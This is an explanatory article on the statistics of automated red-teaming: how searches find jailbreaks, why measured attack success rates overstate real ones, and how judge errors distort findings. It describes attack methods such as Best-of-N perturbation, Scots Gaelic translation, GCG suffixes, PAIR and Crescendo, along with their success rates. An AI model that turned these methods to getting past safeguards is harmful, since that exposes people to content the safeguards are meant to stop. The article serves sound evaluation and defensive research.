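# Replicating the findings of automated red-teaming on new prompts and later model versions

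## Automated red-teaming and what it means to replicate a finding

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it behave harmfully before other people find them. In automated red-teaming, a program does the searching, usually another language model, and it can try hundreds of thousands of inputs against a single target. Many searches look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Others look for insults, leaks of private data or unsafe use of software tools.

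An automated red-teaming search returns a list of inputs, each of which produced at least one response that an automatic scorer marked as harmful. Such a list is easy to make but hard to interpret. Language models draw their responses partly at random, so a prompt that worked once may not work again. The scorer also makes mistakes, and the developer may replace the model within months. Replicating a finding means checking whether it holds on new samples from the same model, on new prompts of the same kind, or on a later version.

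### The search loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic design of automated red-teaming. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores each answer. The classifier acts as the judge, a general term for any model, classifier or person that decides whether a response is harmful. In the paper, the target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher that the team fine-tuned to recognise offensive remarks in dialogue.

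In the first pass, the team sampled half a million questions without using the judge's scores to guide the generator, and the judge marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, 18,444 in all. Three other methods then used those scores. One gave the generator five earlier questions as examples, picked with probability proportional to $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the chance that the reply was offensive. A question with a score near 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score near 0. Another method fine-tuned the generator on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. The most aggressive used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward, here supplied by the judge's score. Under the loosest setting, this drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. The generator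 was mostly producing variations on one theme, so thousands of these successes may amount to a single finding.

Recent systems use the results of each test to guide the next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Microsoft Research, divides the work among a Challenger that writes the probe, a Target and a Judge, and stores every round in a memory. It counts the tests $n$ and failures $f$ so far in each of twelve risk categories. To choose the next category to test, it draws a random number for each from a Beta($f+1$, $n-f+1$) distribution and picks the category with the highest draw. Categories with many failures are picked more often, but those with few tests are still picked sometimes because their draws vary widely. The Challenger then reads the recent results and must vary the persona, language or format so that it does not just rephrase its last success.

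Because the search directs its budget towards whatever fails, Zhang and colleagues caution that their failure rates describe what the search found, not how common failures are in use. When they kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried seven models as Challenger and the same seven as Judge, the measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across the 49 pairings.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use an evolutionary search that mutates prompts and keeps only the variants that score higher or add something new. They count 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compared with 12 for human experts on the same budget. Both this system and *CART* report "reproducibility", but in *CART* it is a rating from 1 to 5 that the Judge assigns after reading a response,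 while Wei and colleagues use the term for a check across repeated runs. Neither measures whether the weakness would appear in the next release.

An item that a search flags is only a candidate until someone confirms it. Perez and colleagues advised using an error-prone classifier only to surface candidates, which other classifiers or people would then validate. Validation can eliminate most candidates. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that mutates prompts to expose behaviour contradicting specific claims about a model. The system automatically flagged 312 candidates, of which 19 survived human validation.

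### Three levels of claim

Suppose a search finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to give harmful advice. The narrowest conclusion is that this prompt works on the checkpoint tested, a checkpoint being one saved set of model weights. To test that conclusion, researchers can send the same prompt to the same checkpoint many times, under the same settings, and count the harmful responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) point out in *The Great Pretender* that researchers commonly skip this step. They count one harmful response as a success, so a prompt that works once in ten tries is scored the same as one that works every time.

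A broader claim concerns a kind of prompt. It may be about an attack template, which is a reusable wrapper for different harmful requests, or about a behaviour pattern, which is the way a model responds to a whole class of inputs. Testing such a claim requires new prompts of the same kind, not repeats of the original. Perez and colleagues did roughly this when they generated 100,000 question templates with a blank for a group of people, filled the blank with the names of many groups, and measured how often the replies were offensive. The rate varied greatly between templates, and the most effective ones drew offensive replies more than half the time. They suggest trying such templates on further groups that people write in by hand. The reinforcement-learning questions with their shared word should be tested in the same way, because only new questions on that theme could show whether the model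 is vulnerable to the theme or just to certain sentences.

The broadest claim is that other models or versions have the same weakness, and testing it requires changing the model. The tester can either send the old prompts unchanged (replay) or run the whole search again on the other model (a new search). *AdversaBench* (2026) used replay. It took prompts that its search had produced against an 8-billion-parameter model, tried them on a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, and found that they transferred, which it interpreted as a sign of general behavioural patterns.

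A replay that produces no failures is harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues tested tool-using agents, stored test cases sent unchanged produced almost no failures, but an adaptive search that started from the same cases found substantial failure rates on every target. Some of these failures may have come from different weaknesses. Still, if old prompts no longer cause failures in a new version, that is poor evidence that the developer has removed the fault.

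Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A prompt may work ten times out of ten but fail when reworded. A template that works on only one request in twenty may still work at that rate on every model in a family.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure at all of these levels is the attack success rate (ASR), which has more than one definition. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Monteuuis and colleagues define it as the share of harmful prompts for which an attack produces a harmful response.

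ASR per attempt and ASR per prompt can differ widely. Suppose we send each of ten prompts ten times to models A and B. On model A, every prompt succeeds exactly once. On model B, one prompt succeeds all ten times and the others never do. Both models give ten harmful responses in a hundred attempts, so the ASR per attempt is 10% for each. But the ASR per prompt, which counts prompts that succeed at least once, is 100% for A and 10% for B. Model A's ten failures are much harder to reproduce than model B's one, but an attacker willing to keep trying could still use them.

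The gap widens with the number of attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One attack method had in effect 392 responses per prompt in which to find a success, and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, and they argue that these rates don't support any conclusion about which method is better.

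In a further experiment they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak at all, fifty times each and with the randomness of the responses turned up. For 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who had compiled the requests, had reported 31% for a single try. (Many of the requests were not really harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues also note, which inflates both figures.)

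The same divergence appears within one data set. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports two separate runs of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The first run sampled each prompt five times and the second 150 times. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate the rate per attempt, but they identified only about half as many prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

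The choice of judge affects an ASR as much as the choice of unit does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three scoring procedures on the same eight attacks and three models, with mean ASRs of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. Readers therefore can't interpret an ASR without knowing the judge, whether the rate counts attempts or prompts, and how many attempts each prompt got.

### Screening and confirmation

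Nobody can test thousands of candidates at length, so the work has two stages. Screening runs a few quick tests on every candidate and keeps the promising ones. Confirmation then tests those on data that wasn't used to choose them.

The second stage needs its own data because screening selects for luck as well as real effects. Among 1,000 prompts that each work one time in twenty, about 23 will succeed at least twice in five tries by chance. Those 23 will have a measured ASR of 40% or more, and if they pass the screen, reusing the screening tries at confirmation would repeat the error. With fresh samples, their measured ASR would fall to about 5%.

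The kind of new data a tester needs depends on the claim. New samples are enough for a claim about a single prompt. A claim about a template needs prompts that the screen never used, because luck in the choice of the original prompts helped get the template noticed. The tester should check a claim about other model versions on a model that had no influence on which candidates were kept.

Broadwater and Broadwater built their study this way, although they aimed to catch failures that the five-sample stage had missed. They trained a predictor on only the five-sample results and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had shown no failure so far. When the predictor scored a prompt, its training data contained no other prompt with the same intent. In the separate 150-sample run, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth failed at least once, compared with 16.0% of all 4,923 prompts.

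The separate run also retested the prompts that had failed at the earlier stage, and 764 of the 771 failed again, though a prompt needed only one unsafe response in 150 to fail. The retest didn't check the judge's accuracy. When an author scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, the two agreed on 80.0% of them. Resampling doesn't correct errors that the judge repeats. When a great many candidates enter confirmation, some false ones will pass even with fresh data. The false discovery rate measures that risk as the expected share of false findings among all those declared.

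### Who depends on the answer

Perez and colleagues wanted red teams to find failures early enough for developers to fix them before release. They discuss several fixes, and the right one depends on how broad the finding is. Blocking a phrase does little beyond stopping that phrase. Removing material from the training data is a deeper fix, and they traced one offensive joke to 546 occurrences in Gopher's training text. If a developer treats a pattern of behaviour as a single bad phrase, the released model will still fail when the wording changes.

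Developers also compare model versions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark figures on prompt injection, which means planting hostile instructions in material that a model reads. An attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.5% on a single attempt and 5.5% within fifteen attempts. Against Opus 5, it was 0.2% and 2.0%. If every test case carried the same 0.2% chance, fifteen independent attempts against Opus 5 would succeed about 3% of the time, not 2.0%, so the successes are probably concentrated in certain cases, which would be the ones to retest first.

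Outside evaluators face the same choice of measure with less access to the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses tests of hijacked AI agents by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the evaluators repeated them. NIST argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to their targets and the defences they face. An evaluator who only replays old prompts will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

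Operators, the firms that build products on another company's model, usually rely on red-teaming findings from a setting unlike their own. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a prompt-injection attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. After an operator upgrades the model, both the weights and the setting differ from those tested, and the operator has to find out which of the old results still apply.

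## Why success rates measured during the search are too high

Screening selects for luck as well as real effects, so the candidates it keeps will, as a group, score lower on new tries. Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. It occurs even when every measurement is done correctly, because each score is a fair estimate of a candidate's success rate only until the tester picks out the high ones.

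Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that people use a best score to answer two questions. One is which candidate did best on the search data, and the other is how well that candidate will do on fresh data. The answers are the same only when there was no search. A developer deciding what to fix needs the answer about fresh data, which the scores in a red-teaming log don't provide.

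### A worked example

Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 candidate prompts are weak and succeed on 2% of tries, while the other 100 are strong and succeed on 40%. A tester tries each prompt five times and keeps it if it succeeds at least twice.

A prompt with success probability $p$ fails all five tries with probability $(1-p)^5$ and succeeds exactly once with probability $5p(1-p)^4$. In every other case the screen keeps it:

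$$P(\text{kept}) = 1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

For a weak prompt this is $1 - 0.90392 - 0.09224 = 0.00384$, so about 38 of the 9,900 weak prompts pass. For a strong prompt it is $1 - 0.0778 - 0.2592 = 0.6630$, so about 66 of the 100 pass. The tester keeps about 104 prompts, and more than a third of them are weak, even though each weak prompt had less than a 1 in 250 chance of passing.

The tester drops prompts that succeeded only once in the screening. The strong prompts produce about 200 successes in their 500 tries, and about 26 of those belong to dropped prompts, which leaves 174. The weak prompts produce about 990 successes, and 913 of those belong to dropped prompts, which leaves 77. The kept prompts therefore have 251 successes in about 520 tries, a screening success rate of 48%.

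On new tries, the 38 weak prompts go back to succeeding 2% of the time and the 66 strong ones 40% of the time, so the expected success rate across all 104 is $(38 \times 0.02 + 66 \times 0.40)/104$, or about 26%.

The rate falls by 22 percentage points, but the weak prompts account for only about 14 of them. The other 8 come from the strong prompts, which scored 53% in the screening because the tester kept only those that had done well. A tester who could remove every weak prompt from the list would still overstate how well the rest work.

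Other screening rules change the result, as the same arithmetic shows:

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | Weak prompts among them | Success rate in screening | Success rate on new tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 successes in 5 tries | 104 | 38 | 48% | 26% |
| At least 3 successes in 5 tries | 33 | 1 | 66% | 39% |
| At least 4 successes in 20 tries | 104 | 6 | 39% | 38% |

Requiring three successes in five tries removes nearly all the weak prompts, but it also loses 68 of the 100 strong ones, and the gap between the two rates grows to 27 points. Giving every prompt 20 tries almost closes the gap but takes 200,000 queries instead of 50,000. Keeping the rough screen and then giving each of the 104 prompts that pass it 20 new tries takes only about 2,100 more queries. However, this retest can't recover the 34 strong prompts that the screen rejected.

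### The size of the effect in practice

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. They study systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best, which is the same selection step that a red-teaming search makes. Let the true scores of $K$ candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, and let each measurement carry an independent error with standard deviation $e$. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score on average by

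$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The overstatement grows with the noise and with the number of candidates, and it shrinks when the candidates really do differ. Jailbreak success rates are a poor fit for normal distributions, since most are near zero and a few are high, so counting cases as in the example above is safer for them. The formula still shows why a large search with few tries per candidate is the worst case.

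In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang compared the score that a loop reported for its final instruction with that instruction's accuracy on 600 questions held back from the search. The reported score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 questions to choose instructions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but with so few questions, single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

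The clearest measurement for jailbreaks comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested a search that makes random small changes to a harmful request until a variant gets a harmful response, with a limit of 10,000 variants. The search had tried each winning variant only once, so each had a recorded success rate of 100%. When the team sent the winning variants to the same models 100 more times each, the variants produced harmful responses on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

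People had reviewed every response that the judge flagged in the search, so false alarms in the first round probably don't explain much of this drop. Most of the winning variants probably did raise the chance of a harmful response, although the search overstated their success rate by a factor of two on one model and nearly seven on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful responses to only 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. Comparing this with the variants' 46.0% somewhat overstates their advantage, because the 46.0% covers only requests for which the search had found a success.

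Reducing the randomness of a model's answers doesn't solve this problem. The temperature setting controls how far a model's choice of words departs from the most likely one, and at temperature 0 the model should in principle always give the same answer. When Hughes and colleagues resampled at temperature 0, most variants either kept working or kept failing, and the average success rate for text was still only 15% to 52%, depending on the model. Commercial models also don't always repeat their answers at that setting. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times at temperature 0, and the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

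### Randomness in the judge and in the target

A candidate can succeed by luck in two ways. The target may happen to give a harmful response that it usually wouldn't, or the judge may mark a borderline response as harmful. Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm tried to measure both in *The Great Pretender*. They ran four automated attacks against five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. They computed the ASR per prompt twice, once counting a prompt as successful after a single harmful verdict and once only after ten harmful verdicts in a row.

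The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 reported combinations of attack, target and judge. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt against another, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute this entire decline to the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, every combination had the same ASR after ten verdicts as after one. When they raised it to 1, the ASR fell by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was for Crescendo, an attack spread over several conversation turns, whose ASR under the ten-verdict rule went from 86% to 32%. Changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 raised the ASR in some cases and lowered it in others, by at most 18 points.

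The target's randomness could still matter despite these results. If the target had written a new response for each of the ten verdicts, even a perfectly consistent judge would have passed some prompts on one try and failed them on the next, and the ASR would have dropped. The ASR stayed level, which suggests that the judge scored the same response ten times. In that case the 12 to 24 points measure only the judge's inconsistency, and asking the target again could lower the ASR further. A judge at temperature 0 gives consistent verdicts, but it also repeats its mistakes.

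The numbers are also less precise than they look. The results section mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are for 1,000. With five repetitions of each attack, 10 prompts would give 50 runs, and a measured ASR of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With 1,000 prompts there would be 5,000 runs, and the interval would be 79% to 81%. Nearly all the differences in the paper are multiples of two points, which is what 50 runs would produce. The effect has the same direction in every combination, and that direction is probably right, but measuring the exact sizes would take a larger evaluation set.

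Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the target repeatedly on the same prompts in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*). They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, drew ten responses to each resulting prompt, and had a judge score every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). The difference between a prompt's highest and lowest scores was zero for most prompts, but it was at least 0.75 for about a quarter of them and the full 1 for nearly a fifth. Some of this spread may come from the judge, because the test doesn't separate variation in the judge's scoring from variation in the target's responses.

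The overall ASR may therefore hardly change when a new temperature makes some prompts work more often and others less, although a tester who checks any one of those prompts will get a different result. Angell and colleagues report two numbers for each prompt, the mean of its ten scores, which they call strength, and the highest of the ten, which they call success. A prompt with one fully harmful response and nine refusals has a success of 1 and a strength of 0.1.

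A search overstates its success rate less when it applies a stricter test before accepting a prompt. In a further experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues had the search accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. Success rates under the later ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 points, and in most cases the rate barely fell between one verdict and ten. The exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where it still fell by 12 to 14 points. Best-of-N may try 10,000 variants of a single request, and with that many, a few borderline responses will pass even a strict test.

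### Failures that a short test misses

Selection also makes the measured success rate of the rejected prompts too low, because some of them were rejected through bad luck. In the worked example, the 9,896 rejected prompts succeed on 1.9% of their screening tries but would succeed on 2.1% of new ones, since they include 34 strong prompts. The average over all 10,000 prompts is unbiased because it involves no selection.

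Broadwater and Broadwater observed this in real data, both in the 16% of Qwen's apparently clean prompts that failed in the longer run and, on a smaller scale, in Gemma 3n E4B, a small model from Google. Of the 5,610 prompts that drew no unsafe response from Gemma in five tries, 214 (3.8%) failed in the separate run of 150 tries. Yet the share of unsafe responses over all prompts was 0.63% in both runs.

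Five tries are too few to estimate a single prompt's failure rate well. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not failing in five tries, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance. With 95% confidence, five tries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45%, while 150 tries without one rule out rates above 2%.

The long runs also show the most extreme form of the winner's curse. Of the 84 prompts that produced failures in Gemma's short run, eight produced none in 150 further tries. Their measured failure rate in the short run was at least 20%, or one failure in five tries, but their true rate is probably below 2%. For Qwen, fewer than 1% of the prompts that produced early failures produced none in the long run. A difference in this direction is expected, because when real failures are rarer, luck accounts for a larger share of the prompts that a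 test flags.

### Whether one success in ten is a false finding

These two errors make it hard to classify an attack that works one time in ten. Monteuuis and colleagues would not count it. They argue that a prompt that reliably produces harmful content is more dangerous than one that did so once by chance, and that counting lucky successes makes published attacks impossible to compare. Developers have a practical reason to agree. If a developer changes the model and then tries such an attack ten times, there is a 35% chance that every try fails even if the change did nothing. It takes 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

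Some low success rates also consist entirely of the judge's false positives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test in which Llama 2 7B answered 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With one response per request, neither a keyword check nor a language-model judge found a success. With 100 responses per request, the keyword check counted a success for every request and the language-model judge for half of them, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. If a judge wrongly flagged just 0.7% of harmless responses, it would report a success for about half the requests after 100 tries each, even if every response was harmless. The paper treats the result as a sign that unsafe behaviour remains beneath the refusals, but it also warns that selecting among many responses amplifies a judge's false positives. The test doesn't show how much of the result comes from unsafe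 behaviour and how much from the judge's errors.

The argument for counting the attack is that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. Under the rule requiring ten successes in a row, the same attack would pass one time in ten billion. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built around the persistent attacker. The method gives each harmful request its own success probability, estimates from a few tries how those probabilities are distributed, and predicts what share of requests will have produced a success after $N$ tries.

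There is also evidence that requests with low success rates form a separate group. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) finds that, with up to 100 tries per harmful request, some requests succeed on nearly every try, others succeed only rarely, and many never succeed. The smooth distribution that Feng and colleagues assume didn't fit this pattern, even after an adjustment for requests that never succeed. Predictions of how many of the rarely successful requests would succeed with a larger budget are therefore uncertain.

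The argument about a persistent attacker is the stronger one, provided that the one-in-ten rate comes from new tries. A prompt that succeeded once in ten tries during a search is only a candidate, and its true rate could be 10%, 1% or zero. Fifty new tries distinguish these fairly well. The chance of three or more successes is 89% if the true rate is 10% and 1.4% if it is 1%. A prompt that gets three or more has a real but low success rate, and the useful result to report is that rate with its uncertainty. The tester should also send the plain request, without the attack, the same number of times. If the plain request also succeeds one time in ten, the model has a weakness, but the attack has not raised the success rate.

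## Judge errors and their effect on confirmed findings

New tries correct for chance variation in the target's responses and the judge's verdicts, but not for a mistake the judge makes every time.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found an error of this kind when they attacked two small Llama models with GCG, a method that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads the response but not the request, flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that human labellers had judged harmless. A check for refusal phrases identified 32 of the 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool was flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. If a prompt reliably produces such a refusal, the same tool will wrongly confirm it as a successful attack, however many new samples the tester takes.

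### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and a tester confirms a candidate if the judge flags at least 10 of 20 new responses. If the errors are spread evenly across all candidates, practically no harmless candidate will pass. But the same 2% could come entirely from one candidate in fifty, with the judge wrongly flagging every response to it. Out of 1,000 harmless candidates, 20 would then pass, and they would also pass a test with 200 new responses each. If ten real jailbreaks also passed, two-thirds of the confirmed findings would be false.

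A search makes candidates that the judge scored too highly more common on the list, because it keeps whatever gets a high score. Best-of-N does this only by trying thousands of variants. Other attacks use the judge's scores to guide the search, so they can learn to produce responses that the judge scores too highly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. The study ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and kept only the responses that an automatic judge had flagged. People then labelled 6,642 of them. The paper reports 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that higher levels of harm were assigned less often. If so, nearly four in five of the labelled responses were harmless, although the judge had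 flagged them all.

In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Human ratings stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed, so further optimisation wasn't making the responses more harmful.

### Refusal, compliance and usable harm

Some of a judge's apparent mistakes are disagreements about what counts as success. A response can avoid refusing without answering the request, or answer it in detail and still be wrong. An attacker gets what they asked for only if the response is both correct and usable.

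In the best-known case, Yong and colleagues (2023) reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Their paper showed the beginning of a response that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the result. The same team reports in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) that when they read GPT-4's full responses, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent, with nothing in them that anyone could act on. They found much the same for several other published jailbreaks. This qualitative check on a model that is now old doesn't supply a better figure than 43%, but it shows that a model can stop refusing and still provide no help.

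*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two judges on 50 requests that were translated into Scots Gaelic and three other languages and sent to three small open-weight models. A check for refusal phrases counted a success in 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model, while a language-model judge that looked at the content counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses from one of the models, Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. In a test of Llama 2 without a jailbreak, the refusal-phrase check gave a success rate of 100% and the language-model judge gave 50%. An author who inspected those responses put the rate at about 42%, though by an informal standard.

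The content judge in that experiment used the scoring rules that Souly and colleagues had written after their failed replication. A language model decides whether the response refuses, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

so a refusal scores zero and so does an empty answer. Souly and colleagues compared this judge and several others with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the check for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average. Their own judge was only 0.01 too high, as was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

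A convincing answer may still be wrong. Souly and colleagues also tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. This may no longer hold for the strongest models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

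Few studies check whether harmful content is correct, even when people do the labelling. Timm and colleagues' labellers judged whether a response was specific enough for an expert to assess, but no expert assessed it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if they would fail in practice. A "true positive" in these studies therefore means a detailed answer to a harmful request, and how much that answer would help an attacker remains unknown.

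For some requests, compliance may not be the right test. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues decided that a fake news response had to be plausible enough to do harm, while for weapons or hacking the model only had to give steps, even if they wouldn't work. Most researchers don't spell out such choices. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

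They then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, of which the human labels counted 48 as successful attacks. Four of the judges show how differently they erred (the last column follows from the other two):

| Judge | Labelled successes found, out of 48 | Other responses flagged | Share of flagged responses that were labelled successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
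| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

The errors also changed which model looked safer. The human labels gave similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, and only its difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The first author assigned all the human labels, so a different labeller might change some of these numbers, but the refusals that OpenAI's tool flagged would be hard to count as successful attacks under any definition.

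### Error rates when real harm is rare

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published one of the more careful validations of a judge. They tested commercial models for jailbreaks that work across a whole field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their judge uses one model, GPT-5.4-mini, to run three separate checks for compliance, relevance and specific harmful details. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three.

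Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 attempts by hand, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of the final labels. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. Of the 196 responses it flagged in this sample, 96% were real jailbreaks.

That last figure depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are. In the sample, 41% of the responses were real jailbreaks, but a search against a well-defended model may produce very few. Suppose it produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are real jailbreaks. At the same error rates, the judge catches about 76 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2.3% of the other 9,900, which is 228. Only a quarter of the 304 flagged responses are then real jailbreaks. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so that share could be from about 15%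 to 41%.

The validation sample included 200 random attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, models on which attacks rarely succeeded. The judge flagged two of these attempts, and both were false positives.

For the other 400 attempts, against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the team chose roughly equal numbers that the judge had and hadn't flagged instead of taking a plain random sample, which affects both error rates. Of the 194 flagged responses, 188 were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. If the judge had flagged only 10% of all responses in the runs that supplied this sample, the same proportions would mean that it missed about 72% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless responses. A tester therefore can't assume that the published rates for this sample hold for another set of responses.

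The judge's misses also affect findings about whole templates. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal in a field if the judge scores it as successful on at least 75% of the field's requests. With a miss rate of 23.6%, a template that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, and one that worked on 90% would score about 69% and usually fall below the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so a template that always worked would score about 67% on average. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models in the main comparison, and the judge's misses may be part of the reason. The misses can't affect every template equally, because an expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3.

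False positives are less of a threat to this kind of finding, because scattered errors at a rate of 2.3% will almost never add up to 75%. But if the judge consistently labels a template's harmless responses as harmful, that template could still pass, because every stage uses the same judge.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can work back from the observed success rate to the true one. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses, $t$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The appendix to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the observed rate $o$ as

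$$o = tp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{o-f}{t-f}$$

In the example above, the judge flags 304 of 10,000 responses, so $o = 0.0304$. With $t = 0.764$ and $f = 0.023$, the formula gives $0.0074/0.741$, or 1%, which is the true rate.

When the observed rate is close to the false-positive rate $f$, small errors in $f$ can greatly change the corrected estimate. If $f$ were 1.1%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the same 304 flags would imply a true rate of 2.6%. If $f$ were above 3.04%, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible. The data are therefore consistent with any true rate from zero to about 2.6%.

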